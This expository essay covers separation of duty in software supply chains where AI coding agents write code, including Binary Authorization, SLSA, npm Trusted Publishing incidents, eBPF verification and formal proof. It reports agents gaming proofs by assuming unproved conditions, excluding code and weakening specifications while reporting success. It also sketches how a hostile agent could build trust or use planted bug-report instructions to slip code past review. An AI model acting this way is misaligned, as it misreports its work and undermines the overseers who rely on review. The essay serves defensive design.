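A record of good patches is evidence of skill and suggests that the contributor understands the project. It is much weaker evidence of good intentions, because a patient attacker would build the same record, as Jia Tan did with two years of useful work. The main protection for projects was that an attacker had to spend months on each one, and few people would.

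Agents reduce the effort this takes. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes an account called Kai Gritun, created on GitHub on 1 February 2026. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and 22 projects had accepted its code. Some of the projects it approached are important to the JavaScript and cloud industries. It emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent", listed its merged work and offered to "start small to prove quality". Its GitHub profile did not mention that it was an AI.

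The account's code had passed human review, and nobody reported anything malicious in it. The account also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, the agent program, so winning customers is enough to explain its behaviour. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, calls the practice "reputation farming" and accepts that it improved the projects. Socket worries that someone with worse aims could use the same method, and that maintainers can't easily tell a record that a person earned from one that an agent produced in bulk.

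Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks, goes somewhat beyond the evidence when it argues that an agent can now build in far less time the kind of reputation that took Jia Tan years. Kai Gritun collected merged patches much faster than Jia Tan, who waited more than three months for the first one. But Jia Tan's attack needed the right to merge changes and publish releases, and there is no report that any project gave Kai Gritun either. An agent can produce patches in bulk, but Collin's trust in Jia Tan also grew out of private collaboration and his own exhaustion. Still, an attacker with many agents could try to win over hundreds of tired maintainers at once and would need to succeed with only one.

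Another weakness of an agent's record is that it belongs to an account, and the operator can change the model or its instructions overnight without changing the account's name. The patches that earned trust may then have come from what is in effect a different author. A person can also change, or lose control of an account, but a known person usually has a job and a reputation to lose.

Labels on AI-assisted contributions would help maintainers only a little. Debian's developers rejected a ban on such contributions in August 2026, and their policy encourages disclosure but doesn't require it (Pogorelec 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). A stricter rule would bind honest contributors but do little to stop an attacker who is already lying about their name. Eugene Neelou of the security company Wallarm, quoted by CSO Online, also opposes banning AI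 contributors and prefers controls that machines can verify.

A contributor with a good record can reasonably get faster replies and more interesting work, but no record should give anyone, human or AI, sole control over the path from source to release. A company that uses a coding agent can build releases only from commits that someone other than the agent has approved, on machines the agent cannot change, and have another party package and sign them. An agent that turned hostile after a year of good patches would then still have to put its backdoor where a reviewer could read it.

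## Google's Binary Authorization and SLSA: running only approved code

If a company requires a second person to approve code before it runs, someone in a hurry will eventually skip that step unless a program enforces it. Google built such a program, Binary Authorization for Borg, for its own data centres. Borg is the system that decides which machines run which of Google's programs. Google (2019) presents Binary Authorization for Borg as a defence against insider risk, meaning harm by an employee or by someone using an employee's stolen credentials. Google later put the program's main ideas into SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), a public standard for protecting software from tampering on its way from source to user.

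### From edit to production

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the company reviews, builds, packages and deploys code. Suppose an agent working for a Google engineer writes the four-line billing patch. Most of Google's code is in one central repository, which requires approval for each change from at least one engineer other than the author. The owners of a system must also approve changes to it.

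An isolated build system then compiles the code and signs a provenance record, which lists the sources, libraries, build settings and a hash (a fingerprint) of the compiled file. Because build scripts can run any code, Google designed the system to stop a build from tampering with its own record or with other builds.

Finally, someone asks Borg to run the new program as the billing service. At Google, the service's identity carries the right to read customer data, and only the people responsible for a service can deploy programs under its identity. Even then, Borg uses Binary Authorization to check that the program meets the billing service's policy before starting it and issuing the credentials for the customer database.

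An author acting alone faces an obstacle on every ordinary route to running unreviewed code. The repository does not accept a change until someone else has approved it. A program compiled on the author's own laptop has no signed build record. If the author sends unsubmitted code to the official build system, the record is genuine but shows that the code did not come from the required place in the repository. Loosening the policy also requires a code change, which needs review.

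Binary Authorization usually checks only indirectly that code was reviewed. The default policy requires code from a specified location in the repository, and Google says that submitting code there "generally implies" a review. The repository's rules therefore have to guarantee the review. If an administrator weakened those rules, Borg would probably still accept code from that location.

Google says it aims to stop anyone acting alone from accessing user data, whether that person is malicious, has lost control of an account or was given access by accident. The same rule can restrain an agent even if nobody knows why it wrote a harmful patch. But only the reviewer considers what the patch does, so a patch that deceives the reviewer will also pass the later checks.

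### Settings, exceptions and emergencies

Approved code can still do harm with the wrong settings. Someone might start the unmodified billing program with an option that writes card numbers to a log file. Google's default policy therefore requires a job's settings to go through the same review as its code, so nobody can change an option at launch on their own.

Some services have looser rules. A service without access to sensitive data may only have to show which source its code came from, or may turn Binary Authorization off altogether. In rare cases, other services can opt out of blocking if they justify it. A separate process checks running jobs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners to any that break the current policy, but it does not stop them. This check helps find jobs that started before a policy became stricter, but it is a poor defence against theft, because a hostile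 program could copy a database in minutes and the owners who receive the alert may be the people who deployed it.

During an outage, engineers may need to run a fix before anyone has reviewed it, so Google provides an emergency override. The engineer has to give a reason, which Binary Authorization logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. It also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. An author who uses the override dishonestly can get code into production but is likely to be caught afterwards. The prospect of being caught may not deter an agent, which has no job to lose, so a company that copies the design should let only people use the override.

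Google also admits that it often lacks the same review controls for changes that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports. Where review before deployment is impractical, notably in the iterative development of machine-learning code, it uses other controls, which it does not describe.

The paper describes a design and gives no measured results. Google does not report how often Binary Authorization blocks a job, how many services are exempt, or how often engineers use the override. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work for Google Cloud, still presented Binary Authorization as current practice in November 2025.

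Google says Binary Authorization was easier to adopt because most of its teams already shared one repository, one build system and one way of deploying programs. Many other companies use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes doesn't check whether a program came from the company's continuous integration (CI) system or was reviewed, so Block, a payments company, wrote its own check.

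### What SLSA requires

SLSA lets people outside a company judge how it made a piece of software. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and added a source track, which covers how people write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). The older build track covers how a build service turns that code into a package.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | The code is in a version control system, such as Git |
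| 2 | A hosted build service signs the record | The platform preserves the history and records how each version came about |
| 3 | The service isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from their scripts | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's own rules |
| 4 | (No such level) | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

According to SLSA's *Build*, a level 1 record helps prevent mistakes but is "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 3 matters most when an untrusted agent can write build scripts, because a script that could read the signing key could sign a false record. SLSA also cites SolarWinds as an attack that the higher build levels would have made harder.

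A package's SLSA level does not cover the libraries inside it. A program at build level 3 can include a library with no provenance, so a careful user has to check each library separately.

For source code, the hosting platform issues a summary stating which level a version has reached. SLSA's *Source* prescribes a format for these summaries that lists values only up to level 3. This is probably an oversight, but it means a program reading the standard field might not be able to confirm two-person review.

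### Checking a package against its record

An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software. SLSA recommends a format from in-toto, an open-source project for recording the steps that produce software. An in-toto attestation has a subject, which identifies a file by its hash, and a predicate, which contains claims about that file. The build service signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the service signed them and that nobody has changed them since.

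Suppose the billing company publishes its program as a package. To keep the hashes real, suppose also that the whole package is a text file containing only the five letters "hello". Its provenance might include these entries:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | billing-1.4.2, with a SHA-256 hash beginning 2cf24dba |
| Repository | The company's billing repository |
| Commit | 9f31c7e |
| Branch | main |
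| Builder | A public build service |

A customer's computer first checks the record's signature with the build service's public key. It then computes the downloaded file's hash using SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, and compares it with the hash in the record. If both checks succeed, the record is genuine and describes this file. The computer then compares the repository, branch and builder in the record with the ones the customer expects.

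Suppose an attacker changes one byte of the file, making the first letter a capital H. The new file's hash begins 185f8db3, which doesn't match the hash in the record, so the computer rejects the package. The attacker could write the new hash into the record, but that would invalidate the signature, and making a new one requires the build service's private key.

An attacker can avoid both problems by copying the repository, changing the letter there and using the same public service to build the copy. The signature is valid and the hash matches, but the record lists the attacker's repository. The customer's computer will reject this package only if it has the original repository's name to compare with the one in the record.

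If the company's own developers had approved the capital H and released it, the package would have passed every check, whether or not the change was harmless. SLSA does not measure the quality of the code or protect users from a producer who means to harm them.

### Two people, or one person with several agents

Level 4 of SLSA's source track requires two "trusted persons" to agree to a change, one of whom can be the person who uploads it. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Its definitions don't mention coding agents, but they are enough to decide several cases that involve agents.

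| Who uploads the change | Who approves it | Trusted people | Meets level 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 2 | Yes |
| Ana, with code an agent wrote | Ben | 2 | Yes |
| Ana, with code an agent wrote | An AI reviewer | 1 | No |
| An agent, for Ana | Ana | 1 | No |
| An agent, for Ana | Ana and Ben | 2 | Yes |
| An agent, for Ana | Another of Ana's agents | 0 | Only with an exception |

The same code needs one human approval if Ana uploads it and two if the agent does. This gives Ana a reason to upload the agent's work under her own name, and Ben may then be the only person who has read it. GitHub's rule for Copilot differs slightly. It disregards the requester's approval, but Ben's approval alone could satisfy a repository that requires only one.

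Google's paper requires approval from an engineer other than the author and doesn't mention agents. If the agent counts as the author, Ana could approve its patch herself. That would meet the requirement as worded but defeat its purpose, since one employee would have controlled both the writing and the approval.

The exception in the last row is for a "trusted robot", a program that SLSA lets an organisation exempt from a policy permanently. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to libraries, and bots that copy code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or its code. A coding agent might pass that test because Ana cannot change its program, but she can change what it writes by asking, and so can an outsider who plants text in a bug report. SLSA does not say whether instructions count as influence. An organisation should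 assume they do, because exempting an agent that takes instructions from Ana would let her change protected code on her own.

SLSA also leaves each organisation to establish that two accounts belong to two people. The platform must authenticate its users and document how it identifies them. An employer can compare accounts with its staff list, but the maintainers of an open-source project may know contributors only by email address, as the XZ Utils maintainer knew Jia Tan. An agent running on a developer's own computer may also be able to use the developer's logged-in account to approve a change. Requiring a physical security key for each approval would make this harder.

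Some of the rules close loopholes that an agent might exploit. Approval applies only to the final version, so the agent in the AISI incident could not have gotten harmless code approved and then replaced it. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. But SLSA only recommends that reviewers consider security, and an approval given without reading the code counts as much as any other. Two people who rely on the same AI reviewer also count as two reviewers, although they are likely to miss the same faults.

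### A valid record from the wrong branch

Maintainers of packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, used to give their CI a long-lived publishing key, which a thief could copy. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, introduced Trusted Publishing as a replacement in July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies it, and npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. If the repository and package are public, npm also publishes a provenance record by default.

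On 1 June 2026, attackers used this system to publish malicious versions of Red Hat's packages, 32 of them according to *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026). BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to push a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches, without touching the protected main branch. npm accepted the packages, which carried valid SLSA provenance.

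In that analysis, Proulx (2026) explains that Trusted Publishing checked the name of the workflow file but accepted it from any branch. The provenance correctly named the temporary branch, but nobody checked it. The rules protecting the main branch did not cover a second path that led straight to publication. Google's default policy should stop a similar attempt because it requires code to come from a specified place in the repository.

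npm maintainers can add some of this protection themselves. npm lets them tie publishing to a GitHub environment, a setting that can require a person's approval before the job runs, but this is optional. Similar abuse continued. In September, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported on another compromised package with valid provenance.

### A repository name with a new owner

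Trusted Publishing also had a flaw in how it identified repositories. GitHub gives each one a permanent number and includes it in its tokens, but npm relied on the owner's and repository's names, which can change. After a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, a stranger could often register the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish new versions of the maintainer's package without stealing anything.

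The security company Bloom tested the attack on its own packages and found more than 1,500 others exposed to it, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). Together, those packages had over a million downloads a month, or roughly 670 each on average, so most were probably obscure. The attack worked only if the maintainer had set up Trusted Publishing but had never used that repository to publish the package, because npm recorded the permanent number at the first successful publication (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026).

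A hijacked release would also have carried a valid provenance record naming the attacker's repository. The attacker had taken over the old name, so a customer checking the repository name in the record would have found the same name npm checked for. A name is therefore a poor way to identify a repository, even in a correctly signed record.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new Trusted Publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, which leaves less time in which someone could take over the name. In April, GitHub (2026) had already warned that the new owner of a recycled name might gain access to cloud services that trusted the previous owner. It also announced that it would add permanent numbers to the part of the token those services check.

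In its statement to Zorz, GitHub did not say whether configurations that had published before the change were also tied to the permanent number. Bloom's researcher said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages, but there is no report that the package was malicious. Bloom, which sells protection against this risk, also estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine. Even a much smaller number would be too many for a developer to check provenance by hand.

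The same fix made npm refuse publishing tokens from workflows triggered by comments, as it already did for those triggered by `pull_request_target`. This closes one way for a stranger's code to reach the registry.

npm's documentation from September 2025 says that the registry still accepts long-lived keys alongside Trusted Publishing unless a maintainer turns them off. InfoQ (2026) described Trusted Publishing in August as optional and unevenly adopted. Some maintainers kept their old keys because each package could have only one trusted workflow, which did not suit projects that publish test versions separately. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that a package could have several. Those projects can now give up their keys, but they have to protect each configuration they add, since it is another way to publish the package.

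## The Linux eBPF verifier: checking code by proof

Google's Binary Authorization and SLSA's source track depend on somebody having approved the code, but Linux's eBPF verifier checks the code itself. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and every other program, so code inside it has more privilege than any ordinary application. eBPF lets people load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what applications do. Before such a program runs, the verifier analyses it and, regardless of who wrote it, accepts it only if it can show that the program stays within set limits on every possible input.

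### Following every path

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps, the first of which examines the program's structure and rejects unreachable instructions and loops. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes the requirement as bounded control flow, meaning the program must finish on every input.

The verifier then simulates the paths through the program without choosing particular inputs. For each register (a small storage slot in the processor), it records whether the register holds a number, a memory address or nothing yet. For a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values.

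Suppose a program has an array of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and uses a byte *i* from a network packet to choose which entry to read. A byte can hold any value from 0 to 255.

| Program | Step | Possible values of *i* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Take *i* from the packet | 0 to 255 | Continue |
| Unsafe | Read entry *i* | 0 to 255 | Reject, because there are no entries 8 to 255 |
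| Safe | Take *i* from the packet | 0 to 255 | Continue |
| Safe | Stop if *i* is greater than 7 | 0 to 7 on the path that goes on | Continue |
| Safe | Read entry *i* | 0 to 7 | Accept |

If the programmer had typed 8 instead of 7 in the comparison, *i* could still be 8 when the program reads the array, so the verifier would reject the program. A test with 100 random packets would miss that value about two times in three.

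Unlike an AI reviewer, which catches only some faults, a correct verifier catches every violation of the limits it enforces, but it also rejects some safe programs. Cai and colleagues give the example of a safe program that writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first record takes up *n* bytes, and the program allows the second at most 800 − *n* bytes, so the second always ends by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately, each as a range from 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

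### Opening the kernel to everyone, and closing it again

At first, only administrators could load eBPF programs. According to a comment in the kernel's source, this restriction would last until a security audit came back clean. In October 2015, Starovoitov wrote in the patch *bpf: unprivileged* that it was "time to liberate eBPF" from the restriction. Starovoitov thought the verifier lacked only a check that programs could not reveal kernel memory addresses, which are useful to attackers. The patch added one, mainly by forbidding programs to do most arithmetic on addresses or to store them where users could read them. From Linux 4.4 onwards, according to the Linux man-pages, ordinary users could load a limited kind of network filter.

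Anyone with an account on such a machine could now submit code to the kernel, so an error in the verifier could let them attack the kernel. Researchers found several such errors. In CVE-2021-3490, the verifier calculated the wrong range of values for some 32-bit operations, so it could accept a program that reached outside its own memory. In the array example, this would be like concluding that *i* is at most 7 when it could be 200.

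In May 2021, *Add kconfig knob for disabling unpriv bpf by default* (Borkmann, 2021) added a kernel build option to disable eBPF for unprivileged users. On 29 October, *Disallow unprivileged bpf by default* (Gupta, 2021) turned that option on by default, and the change went into Linux 5.16. Gupta's draft from two days earlier cited CVE-2021-3490 among its examples, but the final version gives speculative execution as the only reason.

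Modern processors predict which branch a program will take and start running it early. They discard the results of a wrong prediction, but the discarded work can leave traces that another program can measure, and these may reveal secrets. The verifier had shown that the safe program never reads entry 200, but a processor might still read it briefly after a wrong prediction, because the verifier's proof covered what the instructions mean and not everything the hardware does with them.

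Linux distributions gave broader reasons for disabling unprivileged eBPF. NixOS (2022) also cited two flaws that let programs use memory without proper checks, and Ubuntu's entry, *Disable unprivileged BPF by default*, refers to the many security issues found over the years despite verification. The Linux kernel documentation once described unprivileged eBPF as the only known practical way to carry out one class of speculative attack. According to the current version, researchers have since found others. Closing eBPF to ordinary users therefore did not remove the hardware problem.

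Administrators can restore access, and they can give a service permission to use eBPF without making it an administrator. The verifier still checks the programs these privileged users load. This check is useful when an agent writes the code, because the restriction applies to whoever loads a program, so a monitoring service with permission may load one that an agent wrote.

### Making the author supply the proof

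The verifier has to work out why a program is safe without help from the program's author, and do so quickly inside the kernel. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed giving the author most of that work. Under their scheme, proof-carrying code, the kernel publishes a safety policy. The author sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program.

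Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier steps by an allowed rule. Necula and Lee tried the scheme on network filters written by hand in machine-level code. They report that each proof took one to three milliseconds to check and only had to be checked once, after which the filter ran without any further checks. The filters were faster than those made with eBPF's predecessor, the Berkeley Packet Filter.

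Necula set out the theory in more detail in 1997. The kernel doesn't need to trust the author, the author's tools or the network that delivered the program. If someone alters the program on the way, the kernel refuses it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe. The scheme meets the identity condition without signatures because the kernel checks the same file it is about to run.

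The kernel's owners still have to trust the safety policy, the proof checker and the formal description of what each processor instruction does. These are the same for every program, so experts can examine them once instead of reading each new submission.

### Proofs for eBPF

Cai and colleagues describe two recent research systems that bring this idea to eBPF for programs the ordinary verifier cannot prove safe. In the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Hao Sun and Zhendong Su published in 2025, the kernel pauses and requests a proof from an external solver. In Proof-Carrying BPF, from 2026, the compiler prepares the proofs in advance. Together with the existing verifier, these systems allow the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

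For the 800-byte example, let *P* be what the verifier knows when it reaches the second write, and *C* the condition that makes the write safe:

*P*: 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 800

*C*: *n* + (800 − *n*) ≤ 800

The kernel forms the statement *P* ∧ ¬*C*, meaning that the program reaches this point and the write is unsafe. If no value of *n* makes that statement true, the write is always safe. The solver's proof, which the kernel only has to check, has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central steps cancel *n* against −*n*, leaving 800, and then derive the contradiction 800 > 800.

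But the kernel's decision to accept a program now also depends on the proof checker, and BCF's has about 5,000 lines of code. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while trying to describe it formally. Some of its rules were wrong for the fixed-size numbers that computers use. For some kinds of step, it accepted whatever conclusion the proof stated, and 7.2% of the steps in proofs from BCF's own evaluation were of these kinds. The researchers built false proofs that a kernel with BCF accepted. BCF is a set of patches that the standard Linux 6.19 kernel does not include, so these bugs did not expose ordinary machines.

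Their replacement, Keel, comes with proofs, written in the proof language Lean, that it accepts a proof only if *P* ∧ ¬*C* is impossible, uses memory safely, and runs in time at most proportional to the size of its input. The limit on running time means nobody can stall the kernel with an awkward proof. On 1,588 real program files, the kernel made the same decisions with either checker, and Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall.

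Keel still depends on the part of the eBPF verifier that writes *P* and *C*. If that part left out a case, Keel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Keel's guarantee also assumes that the compiler and the formal description of the kernel functions it calls are correct. Another tool, Agni, checks the verifier's range tracking, which failed in CVE-2021-3490, by translating its code into logic. According to Cai and colleagues, the verifier's developers now run Agni in their CI.

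### The falling cost of proof

eBPF programs are small and the limits on them are simple. Proving that a large program does its job used to be too expensive for nearly everyone. seL4, a small kernel with about 10,000 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years to verify.

AI agents now write much of the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching system with 6,657 lines of kernel code. The two researchers designed the overall plan and wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper. The work took 102 days, produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for each line of the kernel, and exposed 11 bugs in xv6. The project isn't directly comparable with seL4, because the researchers proved different properties with different tools.

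In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify security software, including encryption and network protocols. For one encryption scheme, six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work. Philipp estimates that agents reduced the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40, based on a single comparison. The proof showed only that the code had no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array.

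Large projects are still harder than these figures suggest. *Vero* (2026) asked agents to build whole verified repositories, each finished only when it meets every specification. GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications. At that rate, it would finish about 7% of repositories if each had 20 specifications and failures were independent. Newer models probably do better.

Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines, because a small program checks them. If the checker is sound and the theorem is the right one, the result holds even if the agent that wrote the proof was careless or hostile. Choosing the right theorem is the specification problem. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof shows only that the program meets it.

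### Safe code that sends the bill to the wrong person

Suppose the billing company has ten customers, numbered 0 to 9, and keeps their invoices in one array and their email addresses in another. A function takes a customer number *i*, checks that it is between 0 and 9, and should send invoice *i* to address *i*. An agent writes a version that sends invoice *i* to address 9 − *i*.

A proof of memory safety has to show that both array positions exist. The check guarantees that *i* is between 0 and 9, so 9 − *i* is also between 0 and 9. The function has no loop, so it finishes. The proof succeeds even though the function sends customer 3's bill to customer 6.

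The company could add the requirement that address *i* receives invoice *i*. The proof then fails, because for customer 3 the function uses address 6. But a second version of the function could send each invoice to the right customer and a copy to an outsider, and still meet the new requirement, which doesn't restrict who else receives the invoice. To exclude the copy, the specification has to require that the function sends one message and nothing else. Even then, the proof relies on the address list being correct.

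The eBPF verifier has the same limit. A network filter that discards every packet can pass it, because the verifier checks memory use and termination, not whether the filter is useful.

When Philipp's agents wrote a version of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, one of them swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because the specifications didn't cover the order of those values. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, which other people had written.

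*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems from public Python projects, each with a formal specification written by the researchers. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still gave a wrong result for some input. Giving the model a correct specification raised the share of problems solved from 85.0% to 95.1%, but when the model had to write its own, it did no better than without one. The researchers' process for writing specifications used the known correct patches, which a team facing a new problem would not have.

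Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's own specifications passed their audit, but also that 51% of those for solved problems and 92% of those for unsolved ones failed, which would put the overall pass rate below half. The figures may cover different sets, but either way a large share of the specifications were faulty. Most of the faulty ones constrained part of the required behaviour and left the rest free, which is the kind of gap a hostile author would look for. The invoice rule that allowed a copy to an outsider had this fault.

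### When the agent can change the question

An agent that controls the specification can also make a proof easier by proving less. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove some conditions told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding code from the proof in many places. Banning all exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

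Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents sometimes weakened a function's specification when it shared a file with the proof. Putting the two in separate files made it clearer which files the agents could change. In another case, the proof checker accepted a theorem about recovery after a power failure because its proof was valid, but the theorem was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

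Separation of duty therefore applies to specifications as much as to tests. Someone other than the coding agent should decide what to prove, approve any later change to it, and check for assumptions that make the theorem trivially true. People still have to review the specification, but it is shorter than the code. The simplest specification of seL4 is about 3,000 lines, less than a third of the length of its code. The experiments on review tested people reading code, so their catch rates may not apply to specifications, which fewer developers can read.

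### Proof or confinement

Confinement, such as running a program in a sandbox, requires no proof about the program, so it works for large programs in any language, including code nobody has read. It can also stay in place while an agent changes the program every day.

But a sandboxed program keeps the access its job requires. If the billing service can read invoices and send email, it can also send invoices to the wrong people. The company could route the service's email through a separate program that sends each invoice only to the address on record. That rule would stop both faulty versions of the function, but somebody has to write it correctly, so confinement doesn't entirely avoid the specification problem.

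Proof is a better fit where confinement would be too slow or there is no boundary to enforce. An eBPF program runs inside the kernel, so a boundary around ordinary applications does not contain it. One mixed design, *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), replaces the verifier with Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and adds run-time checks for properties that are hard to establish in advance, such as termination. It requires trust in the Rust compiler and its supporting code.

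For most agent-written software, proving the boundary correct makes more sense than proving everything inside it. Xv6 includes a sandbox for unverified programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that a program inside it can print anything on the screen but cannot corrupt the kernel, or change any file except through access it was given at the start. The proof covers every program that runs in the sandbox, so nobody has to repeat it when an agent rewrites one.

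Their theorem does not rule out one program leaking data to another, so an operator who needs secrecy would still have to keep the secrets off that machine. Proving everything a component does is most worthwhile when the component is small and its purpose is easy to state and rarely changes, such as an encryption routine or the check that decides who may read a file. The billing service's tax rules change often and are hard to state completely, so confinement, tests and review by someone who knows the rules are more practical.
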